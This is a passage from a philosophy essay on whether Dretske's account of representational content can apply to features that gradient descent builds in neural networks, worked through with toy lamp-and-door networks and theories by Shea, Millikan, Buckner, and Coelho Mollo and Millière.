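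Ludwig considers the reply that a state's content at least helps us find the real cause. He finds it mysterious why we would then cite the content when we could cite the earlier indication directly. An engineer studying a network might have a practical reason, since the training history is often unavailable and the finished feature is the only evidence of it. Content would then be a useful clue to the structuring cause, which is less than Dretske wanted.

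These objections apply as much to the rat as to the network, whether or not the rat's light detector existed before training. Joint shaping adds only one complication. C's incoming weights change during training, so we have to treat the C that occurred together with F early on and the C we find at the end as the same state, much as we treat a growing nerve cell as the same cell.

### When does the unit begin to represent the lamp?

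Dretske holds that C acquires its meaning when its indicating F first helps to explain something. With a ready-made detector, this could be at the first rewarded press. That point is harder to identify when the detector itself is still developing. Stich (1994) raised this problem in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of the philosopher Andy Clark's work on neural networks. Clark had suggested that a trained network represents a pattern by the activity of its hidden units. Stich replied that this activity changes gradually during training, and asked when the network starts to represent the pattern and whether it does so to a greater degree as it becomes more accurate.

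On the weaker notion of indication, Dretske's dating implies that the unit in run 4 acquires its function on the second step, when its correlation with the lamp first contributes to its readout weight. At the start of that step, the correlation is 0.08. If a positive value means "lit", the unit is right only half the time, because the noise still determines the sign. It would be odd to say that the unit already had the function of indicating the lamp and that half of its positive values were mistakes.

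If C is the state of having a positive value, C begins to indicate the lamp in Dretske's strict sense only later, on the eighth step. On the seventh step, w1 reaches 0.527, just below the noise weight of 0.535. On the eighth, w1 is 0.696 and the noise weight is 0.483. From then on, the unit is positive whenever the lamp is lit and negative whenever it is dark, regardless of the noise. The probability that the lamp is lit, given a positive value, jumps from a half to 1. C can then help to explain the growth of the readout weight from 0.58 to about 0.90.

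So there can be a sharp beginning even in gradual training. But gradient descent applies the same smooth formula at the seventh and eighth steps, and the readout weight was already growing quickly. The date matters to someone who reads the unit by its sign, but this network's output uses the unit's whole value. A different rule for reading the unit would give a different date.

We could say instead that representing comes in degrees, as Stich suggests his question might imply. He notes that this differs from the notion in theories that compare thought to a language, where a system either has a symbol for something or doesn't. Dretske could also leave the boundary vague. A child can learn the word "bird" even if nobody can name the day it happened. I find leaving the boundary vague more natural, but it means giving up the idea that meaning starts at the first moment when indication explains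 anything.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Selection offers another way to defend the "because". Teleosemantic theories base content on function, which they usually explain by past selection. If training selects features for what they indicate, it may not matter whether they indicated it from the beginning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that language models can have a selection history that gives their states the function of carrying information about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* replies that models face serious, neglected difficulties in meeting this requirement, and concludes that the features of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) looks for an account of content that doesn't depend on a system's causal history.

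Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the comparison with selection most directly. They argue that weights that reduce prediction error tend to survive training, much as traits that improve fitness tend to survive in a population. They acknowledge an important difference, which is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. But they don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

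Training also differs from natural selection in that selection needs a population whose members vary, some of which leave more descendants than others. A standard training run has one network, and each step replaces its weights with slightly different ones. The program chooses these changes by calculating the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, without trying out several versions and discarding the worse ones. At the start of run 4, it calculates that raising w1 by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.001, and it changes w1 accordingly.

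The lack of real variants in gradient descent matters less than it first appears, because a procedure that has them could do nearly the same thing. Suppose the trainer made thousands of copies of the network, altered each copy's weights slightly at random, and averaged the alterations, counting each in proportion to how much it reduced the loss. The average would point in almost exactly the direction of the gradient descent step. It would be surprising if features acquired functions from this slow procedure but not from the calculation that replaces it. Still, on these theories functions depend on what actually happened, and in gradient descent the rival variants never existed, so someone who insists on actual rivals can consistently refuse to count it as selection.

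Rivals do exist inside a network, however. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, argue that a trait can get a function by persisting where others in the same population don't, even if nothing makes copies of itself. Their example is a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Eating red things brings a reward, so the first connection survives and the second disappears. On their view, the surviving connection acquires the function of making the rat eat, and its activity can represent something edible (or something red, on another version of the theory).

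The philosopher Justine Kingsbury thinks that selection requires reproduction. Kingsbury argues that someone who considers two hypotheses and keeps one has sorted them, but has not selected between them in the relevant sense, since neither reproduced. Garson and Papineau reply that the restriction is arbitrary.

If Garson and Papineau are right, the networks in the table contain selection of this kind, since one unit's readout connection persists while the other's fades to zero. Even in run 1, the unit's two incoming connections form a small competing population. Only the connection from the lamp persists, and that connection makes the unit indicate the lamp. So shaping a feature doesn't exclude selection in Garson and Papineau's sense, and may extend it to the feature's inputs. But their rat, like Dretske's, begins with neurons that are already tuned, so they would have to accept this extension.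 Nicholas Shea's account, which lets learning supply functions directly, might make the comparison with selection unnecessary.

### Does training explain this network or only a population?

Dretske did not rest his account on natural selection because he held that, unlike learning, it cannot explain why C causes M in a particular animal. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes a similar argument. He holds that natural selection explains why a population consists of well-adapted animals, but not why any one of them has the traits it has, just as an audition explains why everyone in a choir can sing, but not why any particular member can. Helgeson (2013) states the claim precisely in *What selection can and cannot explain*. Selection can't explain why an organism has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits".

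In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) sets out Sober's argument using a family tree of organisms that each have one parent. One organism has trait G and leaves two offspring, both with G, while another has trait B and leaves none. If selection had favoured B instead, the first organism would have left no offspring, or offspring that still had G. Either way, none of those same offspring would have had B. Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why the offspring have G.

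Laurier (1995), in *Fonction d'indication et sélection naturelle*, rejects Dretske's contrast, arguing that functions of indicating have the same explanatory value whether they come from natural selection or individual learning. Birch also rejects the conclusion of Sober's argument, because he thinks it uses a faulty test of explanatory relevance.

Gradient descent falls on the learning side of this dispute. The same network starts run 4 with no sensitivity to the lamp and ends it as a lamp detector, and it would have acquired different features if it had been trained on a different target. Sober's argument therefore doesn't apply here, whether or not he is right about natural selection. If Dretske's contrast is sound, it helps the case for networks, since training changes the individual just as conditioning changes the rat. If Laurier is right, being on the learning side gives no special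 advantage, but the case for networks is no weaker.

Developers sometimes also use something closer to natural selection, as when they train several networks from different random starts and release the best one. That choice explains why the released network performs well, just as auditions explain why a choir's members sing well. It doesn't explain how that network came to have its features.

A related dispute is whether selection can explain where new traits come from, or only how they spread. Mutation produces the variants, and a single round of selection only keeps some of them. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that selection over many generations does more, because earlier selection changes which new traits are likely to arise. Suppose a useful trait needs two mutations, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. If only one animal in a thousand carries the first, both will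 occur together in about one birth in a billion. If selection has already spread the first to the whole population, the combination will arise in about one birth in a million, which makes it a thousand times more likely.

Neander's point concerns complicated traits that build up over time, and Birch reports that later writers disputed whether such traits escape Sober's argument. Training can be defended more directly. In run 4, the error causes w1 to rise from zero and then helps to maintain it. The same process therefore explains both the origin and the persistence of the feature, rather than only preserving a sensitivity to the lamp that arose at random. This makes gradient descent a poor example of selection, but a better explanation of why a particular network has its features.

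### How the three readings fare

On the prior-indication reading, joint shaping does break Dretske's condition. Run 4 fails because its unit affected the output before it indicated the lamp. Runs 1 and 2 fail too, because their units had a readout weight of 0.1 from the start. Run 3 passes if a correlation of 0.32 counts as indication, because its readout weight started at zero. After one training step, run 3 had exactly the weights that run 1 started with. A historical theory can treat identical networks differently when their pasts differ, but these pasts differ only in whether a readout weight of 0.1 came from a random draw or from one step of training. It's hard to believe that the content of the finished unit depends on that.

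Runs 1 and 2 pass on the relaxed version of this reading, which considers only the control that training adds. Run 4 also passes if we consider each increase in its readout weight separately, since every increase follows some correlation with the lamp. But the reading then no longer requires a detector that existed before learning, which makes it the same as the step-by-step reply.

The selectivity reading gives a mixed result. Each of the five runs has only one unit, so training has no rival units to choose between. Network A passes because its unit 1 won by correlating with the lamp. In network B, unit 1 won because it had more influence, so the network fails at the start. After the first step, however, network B's unit 1 leads in both influence and correlation, with a readout weight of 0.246 and a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.082 and 0.08 for unit 2. Either lead alone would be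 enough to keep it ahead.

If unit 1 had not been the better indicator, it would still have won at that point through its larger readout weight. By the simple test, then, indication was irrelevant, but so was the readout weight. Birch criticises tests of this kind with the example of a traveller in London who can't get to Paris because there are leaves on the line and the French drivers are on strike. Removing either obstacle alone wouldn't have got him there, but both help to explain why he is still in London.

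Birch prefers a method proposed by Michael Strevens. We start with the most plausible story in which the other outcome happens, then ask which actual events would have to be different. For unit 2 to win from that point, it would need to overcome both of unit 1's leads, so both belong in the explanation. On this view, indication is part of why unit 1 won, though it doesn't explain how unit 1 got ahead on the first step. Ordinary networks start with units that differ in both tuning and influence, so most of their features probably have mixed histories like this.

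On the dependence reading, joint shaping does not break the condition. In runs 1, 3 and 4, the unit would not have gained lasting control over the output if the trainer had kept w1 at zero throughout. In run 2, freezing w1 at zero instead of 0.2 would likewise have made the readout weight shrink. Network B also meets the condition, because its first unit would have lost its influence to the second if it had never become sensitive to the lamp.

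However, control should be measured by the unit's effect on the output, not by its readout weight alone. Suppose the trainer lets run 1 continue for five steps, then sets w1 to zero and holds it there. The readout weight falls from 0.64 but settles at about 0.44, because training removes the noise first. Much of the unit's connection to the output remains, but the unit no longer sends anything through it, so it has lost its control over M.

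The dependence reading still excludes some features. A unit whose value is always 1 fails because any influence it gains doesn't depend on indication. The lamp detectors pass because their influence does depend on indication, even though their tuning also depends partly on their influence. If Dretske's "because" requires only this dependence, gradient descent complicates his account of how a state gets its function but doesn't refute it. If he meant that the indicator must exist before it is recruited, most features that training builds are outside the theory, along with much of what animals learn.

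## If the indicator was not there first, what fixes a feature's content?

Suppose a feature built by training can meet Dretske's condition, so that it controls the output because of what it indicates. Any feature indicates several things at once, and the condition must still pick out the one the feature represents. Dretske already faced this problem with indicators that existed before learning, but it gets harder when training also changes what the feature indicates.

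### Which butterflies does the bird avoid?

In Dretske's example, a bird learns to avoid monarch butterflies and then also avoids viceroys. Lockery and Stich add that one monarch the bird ate had stored none of the substance from milkweed that makes monarchs taste foul. So the state C that makes the bird avoid these butterflies indicates foul-tasting monarchs, at least in the weaker sense, as well as monarchs in general and the larger class of monarchs and viceroys.

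Dretske's rule is that C represents the condition whose indication explains why C causes M. Only the foul-tasting monarchs punished the bird, so by this rule C seems to represent only them. Lockery and Stich object by comparing the bird to a rat whose lever presses bring food during only some flashes of a light. By the same reasoning, the rat's C would represent only the rewarded flashes. But the rat presses at unrewarded flashes too, and its C cannot distinguish the two kinds. It seems more natural to say that the rat has learned about the light.

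If C represents all monarchs because the bird can't tell the foul-tasting ones from the rest, then it must also represent viceroys, which the bird can't tell from monarchs. By this reasoning, C represents whatever sets it off, so it can never misrepresent anything. Lockery and Stich conclude that the idea of a function is too weak to settle which of these contents C has. They think biologists can still explain the bird's behaviour by citing what C indicates and how the bird learned, without giving C a single exact content.

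Buckner argues that neither notion of indication solves the problem, because the strict one rules out mistakes during learning and the weaker one leaves several possible contents, all correlated with reward.

### A true cue and a shortcut

A similar choice can arise in a small network. Suppose the network receives two numbers from each photograph of the Skinner box, and the target F is again +1 when the lamp is lit and −1 when it is dark. One number comes from the bulb and always equals F. The other comes from the cage door. In 90 per cent of the photographs, the door is open if the lamp is lit and shut if it is dark. The door fills more of the picture, so its number is +3 when it is open and −3 when it is shut. Machine-learning researchers call an easy but unreliable cue like the door a shortcut.

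The network has one linear unit. Its readout weight starts at 0.1 and its incoming weights start at zero, so at first the unit indicates nothing. While the output is near zero, the residual error is almost exactly F, and each incoming weight grows in proportion to the average of F times its input. That average is 1 for the bulb and 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 for the door. The first update therefore increases the door's weight 2.4 times as much as the bulb's, although the door is the less reliable cue.

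The table shows the network's training with a step size of 0.1. The outputs are for photographs with a lit lamp, for which the right answer is 1.

| Steps | Weight on bulb | Weight on door | Output, door open | Output, door shut | Correlation of unit with lamp | Correlation of unit with door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.008 | −0.006 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.426 | 0.88 | −0.51 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
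| 46 | 0.669 | 0.219 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| At convergence | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Under gradient descent, the model eventually stops using the door, because the bulb predicts the target perfectly. This takes a while because the two cues disagree in only one photograph in ten. The weight on the door keeps growing until step 15, and until step 46 the output follows the door whenever the cues disagree.

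Suppose the trainer stops after 20 steps. The unit is now positive whenever the door is open and negative whenever it is shut. For a photograph of an open door and a dark lamp, its value is 0.94. Either the unit represents the lamp and is wrong about this photograph, or it represents the door and is right.

On the strict notion of indication, the unit represents the door, because when its value is positive, the probability that the door is open is 1, but the probability that the lamp is lit is only 0.9. The unit would then have made no mistakes during training. On the weaker notion, it indicates both, and choosing the higher correlation would again favour the door. But under that rule, a feature would nearly always represent a surface appearance rather than the thing that matters to the learner.

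Dretske's own rule doesn't settle the matter either. On the second training step, about 85 per cent of the growth in the readout weight comes through the door input, which suggests that the unit gained control by indicating the door. But the door gained influence only because it usually matched the lamp. If the door had been open or shut at random, the weight on its input would have stayed at zero.

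In the rat's case, what C indicates stays the same while learning connects C to the lever press, so at least the possible contents stay the same. In the network, they change during training, and the fact that best explains one step may not best explain another. The bird also has no cue that separates foul-tasting monarchs from harmless ones, whereas the network has a perfect cue and is already using it after 20 steps, though too weakly to outweigh the door.

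Better measurements of correlation won't solve this problem. Landau and Keren (2026) make a similar point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* about research that compares the internal activity of different AI models. As models get larger, they increasingly treat the same inputs as similar, and some researchers infer that the models are approaching the structure of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that this convergence leaves open what any internal state represents. Two copies of the door network would match perfectly, and we would still have to ask whether they represent lamps or doors.

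### Information first, representation later

Several theories of content don't require an indicator to exist before learning. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea argues that a network's hidden units usually carry information before training but represent things only after it. Information in this sense is just correlation, and nearly every state correlates with something.

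Shea argues against Jerry Fodor, who held that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis. Testing a hypothesis about carburettors requires already being able to represent carburettors, so Fodor concluded that most of our concepts are innate. Shea replies that learning can build a new representation out of parts that represent nothing. In one network for classifying colours, each of the 96 input units holds a single digit of an eight-digit binary number. The digit carries some information about the colour, but it makes sense only as part of the whole number.

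Shea's main example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn written English into speech sounds. Before training, the patterns of activity in its hidden layer formed no relevant groups. Training corrected only the sounds at the output, yet the hidden patterns came to form two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. The rest of the network used this division to help produce the right sound.

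Shea uses a theory called infotel semantics to say what these patterns represent. On this theory, a state correlates with many things, and it represents the one whose correlation with it explains why training led the system to behave as it does. Tracking the difference between vowels and consonants helped NETtalk produce the right sounds, so the hidden patterns represent vowels and consonants. The same layer carried information before training but did not yet represent anything.

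Shea thinks babies learn to recognise faces in a similar way. Within half an hour of birth, they prefer to look at moving shapes arranged roughly like a face. The light reaching a newborn's eyes already carries information about which face belongs to John, but nothing in the baby uses it to respond to John in particular. The baby comes to represent John only after learning to recognise him and treat him differently from other people.

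On infotel semantics, the unit in the door network seems to represent the lamp. The training errors measured how far the output was from the state of the lamp, and the unit reduced them by correlating with the lamp. Its correlation with the door helped only because the door usually matched the lamp. On this view, the unit is wrong whenever it follows the door and the door does not match the lamp.

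NETtalk makes this answer less certain. The trainers wanted the right sounds, but Shea takes the hidden layer to represent something else that helped the network produce them. A unit might likewise represent the door as a step towards determining whether the lamp is lit. This would be plausible in a larger network whose later layers weighed a door unit against other evidence. The one-unit network has no later layers, so the lamp seems the better answer.

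Shea also applies Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence to NETtalk. On this theory, a state represents vowels and not, say, letters of certain shapes if its correlation with the shapes depends on its correlation with vowels, but not the other way round. Shea supports this reading by considering how training would have gone without the link to vowels.

For the door network, the answer depends on whether we imagine a change during training or after it. If the door had opened and shut at random during training, the unit would have learned to track the lamp alone, which suggests that its correlation with the door depends on its correlation with the lamp. If we instead keep the weights from step 20 and let the door open and shut at random from then on, the unit's correlation with the door hardly changes, at 0.97, while its correlation with the lamp falls to 0.25. This suggests that its correlation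 with the lamp depends on the door.

Shea gives up part of what Dretske wanted. Correlations and weight changes explain how NETtalk's hidden layer developed, and the layer's content plays no part in that explanation. Shea can therefore accept Ludwig's objection that a state acquires its content too late to explain why C causes M. On Shea's account, content explains only what the trained network does with the state.

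### Content from use

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau give more weight to what happens after a state occurs. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) uses the example of a monkey that gives a call and another that responds to it. In Millikan's terms, the first monkey is the producer and the second is the consumer. The call's content is the circumstance in which the consumer's response would be appropriate.

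In the door network, the consumer is the readout. A positive value in the unit raises the output, which is appropriate only when the lamp is lit, so the unit represents the lamp. The unit already represented the lamp after the first step, when its correlation with the door was 0.997. A theory based on use therefore doesn't require a good indicator before training, or even a very good one afterwards.

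But the same reasoning brings back Lockery and Stich's objection. Just as avoiding a butterfly helps the bird only if the butterfly tastes foul, pressing the lever helps the rat only if food will follow. The rat's state would then represent that pressing will bring food, and it would be wrong at every unrewarded flash. This may be less strange than Lockery and Stich suggest. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that prey animals may often represent a predator when there is none, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. Similarly, a rat that loses little by pressing for nothing could be wrong most of the time.

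For Dretske, C's indicating F explains why C causes M. On a theory based on use, C may represent a condition that it indicates badly, so its indicating that condition may explain little about how C came to cause M. C's content is better at explaining why the output succeeds or fails. When the unit is positive, the output is right if the lamp is lit and wrong if it is dark.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines use with correlation. On this theory, a system needs a task, an outcome that natural selection, learning from feedback or the system's own persistence has stabilised. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system performs that task. In the door network, the feature's correlation with the door explains good performance only through the lamp, so the feature again seems to represent the lamp. Shea's theory is probably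 closer to Dretske's than a theory based purely on use, because the correlation that fixes the content also helped to stabilise the behaviour.

Landau and Keren describe how Shea's theory treats Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates in a swamp. Swampman's brain states would have no settled content at first, but they could acquire it once he began learning from feedback. By the same reasoning, if lightning produced the weights of the door network, its unit would represent nothing until further training gave it a task.

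### Content in the weights

The weights themselves might also have content. Skokowski (1996), in *Mental Content and the Causal History of Neural Substrates*, starts from a strict definition on which B carries information about A if A causes B and B occurs only if A occurs. A network's learning history causes it to have its weights, and Skokowski argues that those weights would practically never occur without that history, since weights that could distinguish a submarine's sonar signal from a rock's are extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The weights therefore carry information about the learning history.

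*Structural Content* (2022) similarly argues that learned connections carry content that helps explain behaviour, even though the learner never uses it explicitly in reasoning. A person might acquire such an implicit belief without noticing what they learned it from.

This approach keeps much of Dretske's explanation. The learning history causes the weights, and the weights explain why the network's output rises when the door is open. But a weight stays the same from one photograph to the next, so it can't be wrong about the lamp in a particular photograph. The content of the weights therefore doesn't determine whether the unit is mistaken when the door is open and the lamp is dark.

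The weights also preserve only part of the training history, because each update in this network depends only on a few averages over the training photographs. In a different set of photographs, the door might always match the lamp but open and shut by varying amounts. When the lamp is lit, the door's number is 4.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half. When the lamp is dark, the door's number is −4.2 or −0.6, equally often. The average of F times the door's number is still 2.4, and the average of the door's number squared is still 9. Training on these photographs would therefore produce exactly the same weights at every step as training on the original ones.

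In that history, the door was never misleading. Either set of photographs could have produced the weights, so the weights don't carry the information, in Skokowski's sense, that the door was sometimes misleading. Applying a theory that bases content on the learning history requires knowing that history, and the finished network may not be enough to reconstruct it.

### Content from later corrections

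On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state's content is whatever the learner's own error correction would make the state better at indicating, if it changed the state at all. The door network's unit would then have a definite content after 20 steps. Because further training would make the unit track the lamp, it would already represent the lamp, even though it still follows the door when the two conflict.

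However, Buckner would not apply the theory to this network. Its trainer supplies the right answers, and he objects that the trainer would then be doing what a theory of content has to explain. He is interested in learners that predict their own future inputs. For example, an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck may expect to hear quacking, notice that there is none, and revise how it recognises ducks without being told of its mistake.

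Buckner hopes this approach can help with disputes in animal psychology. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee tended to take food that a dominant rival couldn't see and avoid food in plain view. For two decades, researchers disagreed about whether the chimpanzee represents what its rival sees or only the direction of the rival's gaze. The door and the lamp raise the same kind of question, and in both cases he would ask what the learner would come to track better as it corrected its errors.

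A feature's content depends on what the learner would encounter. If the door always matched the lamp, no error would distinguish them, and the theory could not determine which one the feature represents. The theory also has to include corrections that would happen, since developers may freeze a network's weights before the corrections take place.

Future corrections can't explain how the unit gained the control it already has. Buckner stresses that the theory involves no backwards causation, because each correction compares a present prediction with a present input. But on this theory, content mainly helps explain where the learner is heading and why it changes after a mistake, whereas Dretske wanted content to explain why C came to cause M.

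### What could a language model's features represent?

In the final 2026 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply theories of this kind to language models. They argue that an internal state can refer to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Neither condition requires the state to have carried the information before training.

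A model trained only on text can meet the information condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. The people who wrote the model's training text experienced the world directly or learned about it from others, so a similar chain connects the model to the world.

The condition about selection is harder to meet. A model can succeed or fail at predicting the next word without any direct check against the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning. The 2023 version of their paper discusses training in which people rank a model's answers partly by how truthful they are. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world, so this training could give internal states the function of carrying information about the world. In their summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they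 also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. For instance, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position on the board because this helps it predict the next move.

The argument from fine-tuning faces a version of the door problem. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If their approval matches the truth for 90 per cent of answers, a feature that tracks their approval will lead to more reward than one that tracks the truth. We had reason to choose the lamp in the door network because it determined the error. Here the raters' approval determines the reward, so the same reasoning suggests that the feature represents what raters will approve of.

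Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the ultimate function of this training is to produce true answers, even if the training measures truth by approval. But this reply seems to rely on what the developers wanted when they hired the raters, much as the thermostat's function depends on its engineer. Dretske was looking for content that doesn't depend on a designer's purposes. Their argument seems stronger for tasks where the world determines the reward more directly, as when a robot gets credit for actually picking up a cup.

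Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider the possibility that a model's contents don't match human concepts at all. The door network's unit may be a simple example. After 20 steps, changing the door from open to shut lowers the output by 1.39, while changing the bulb from lit to dark lowers it by 0.36. Perhaps the unit represents some mixture of the door and the lamp that was useful during training, rather than either one alone. But Coelho Mollo and Millière still want a theory of content to explain how a state can be wrong, and it is hard to say what would make this unit's value wrong if it represented only the mixture it computes.
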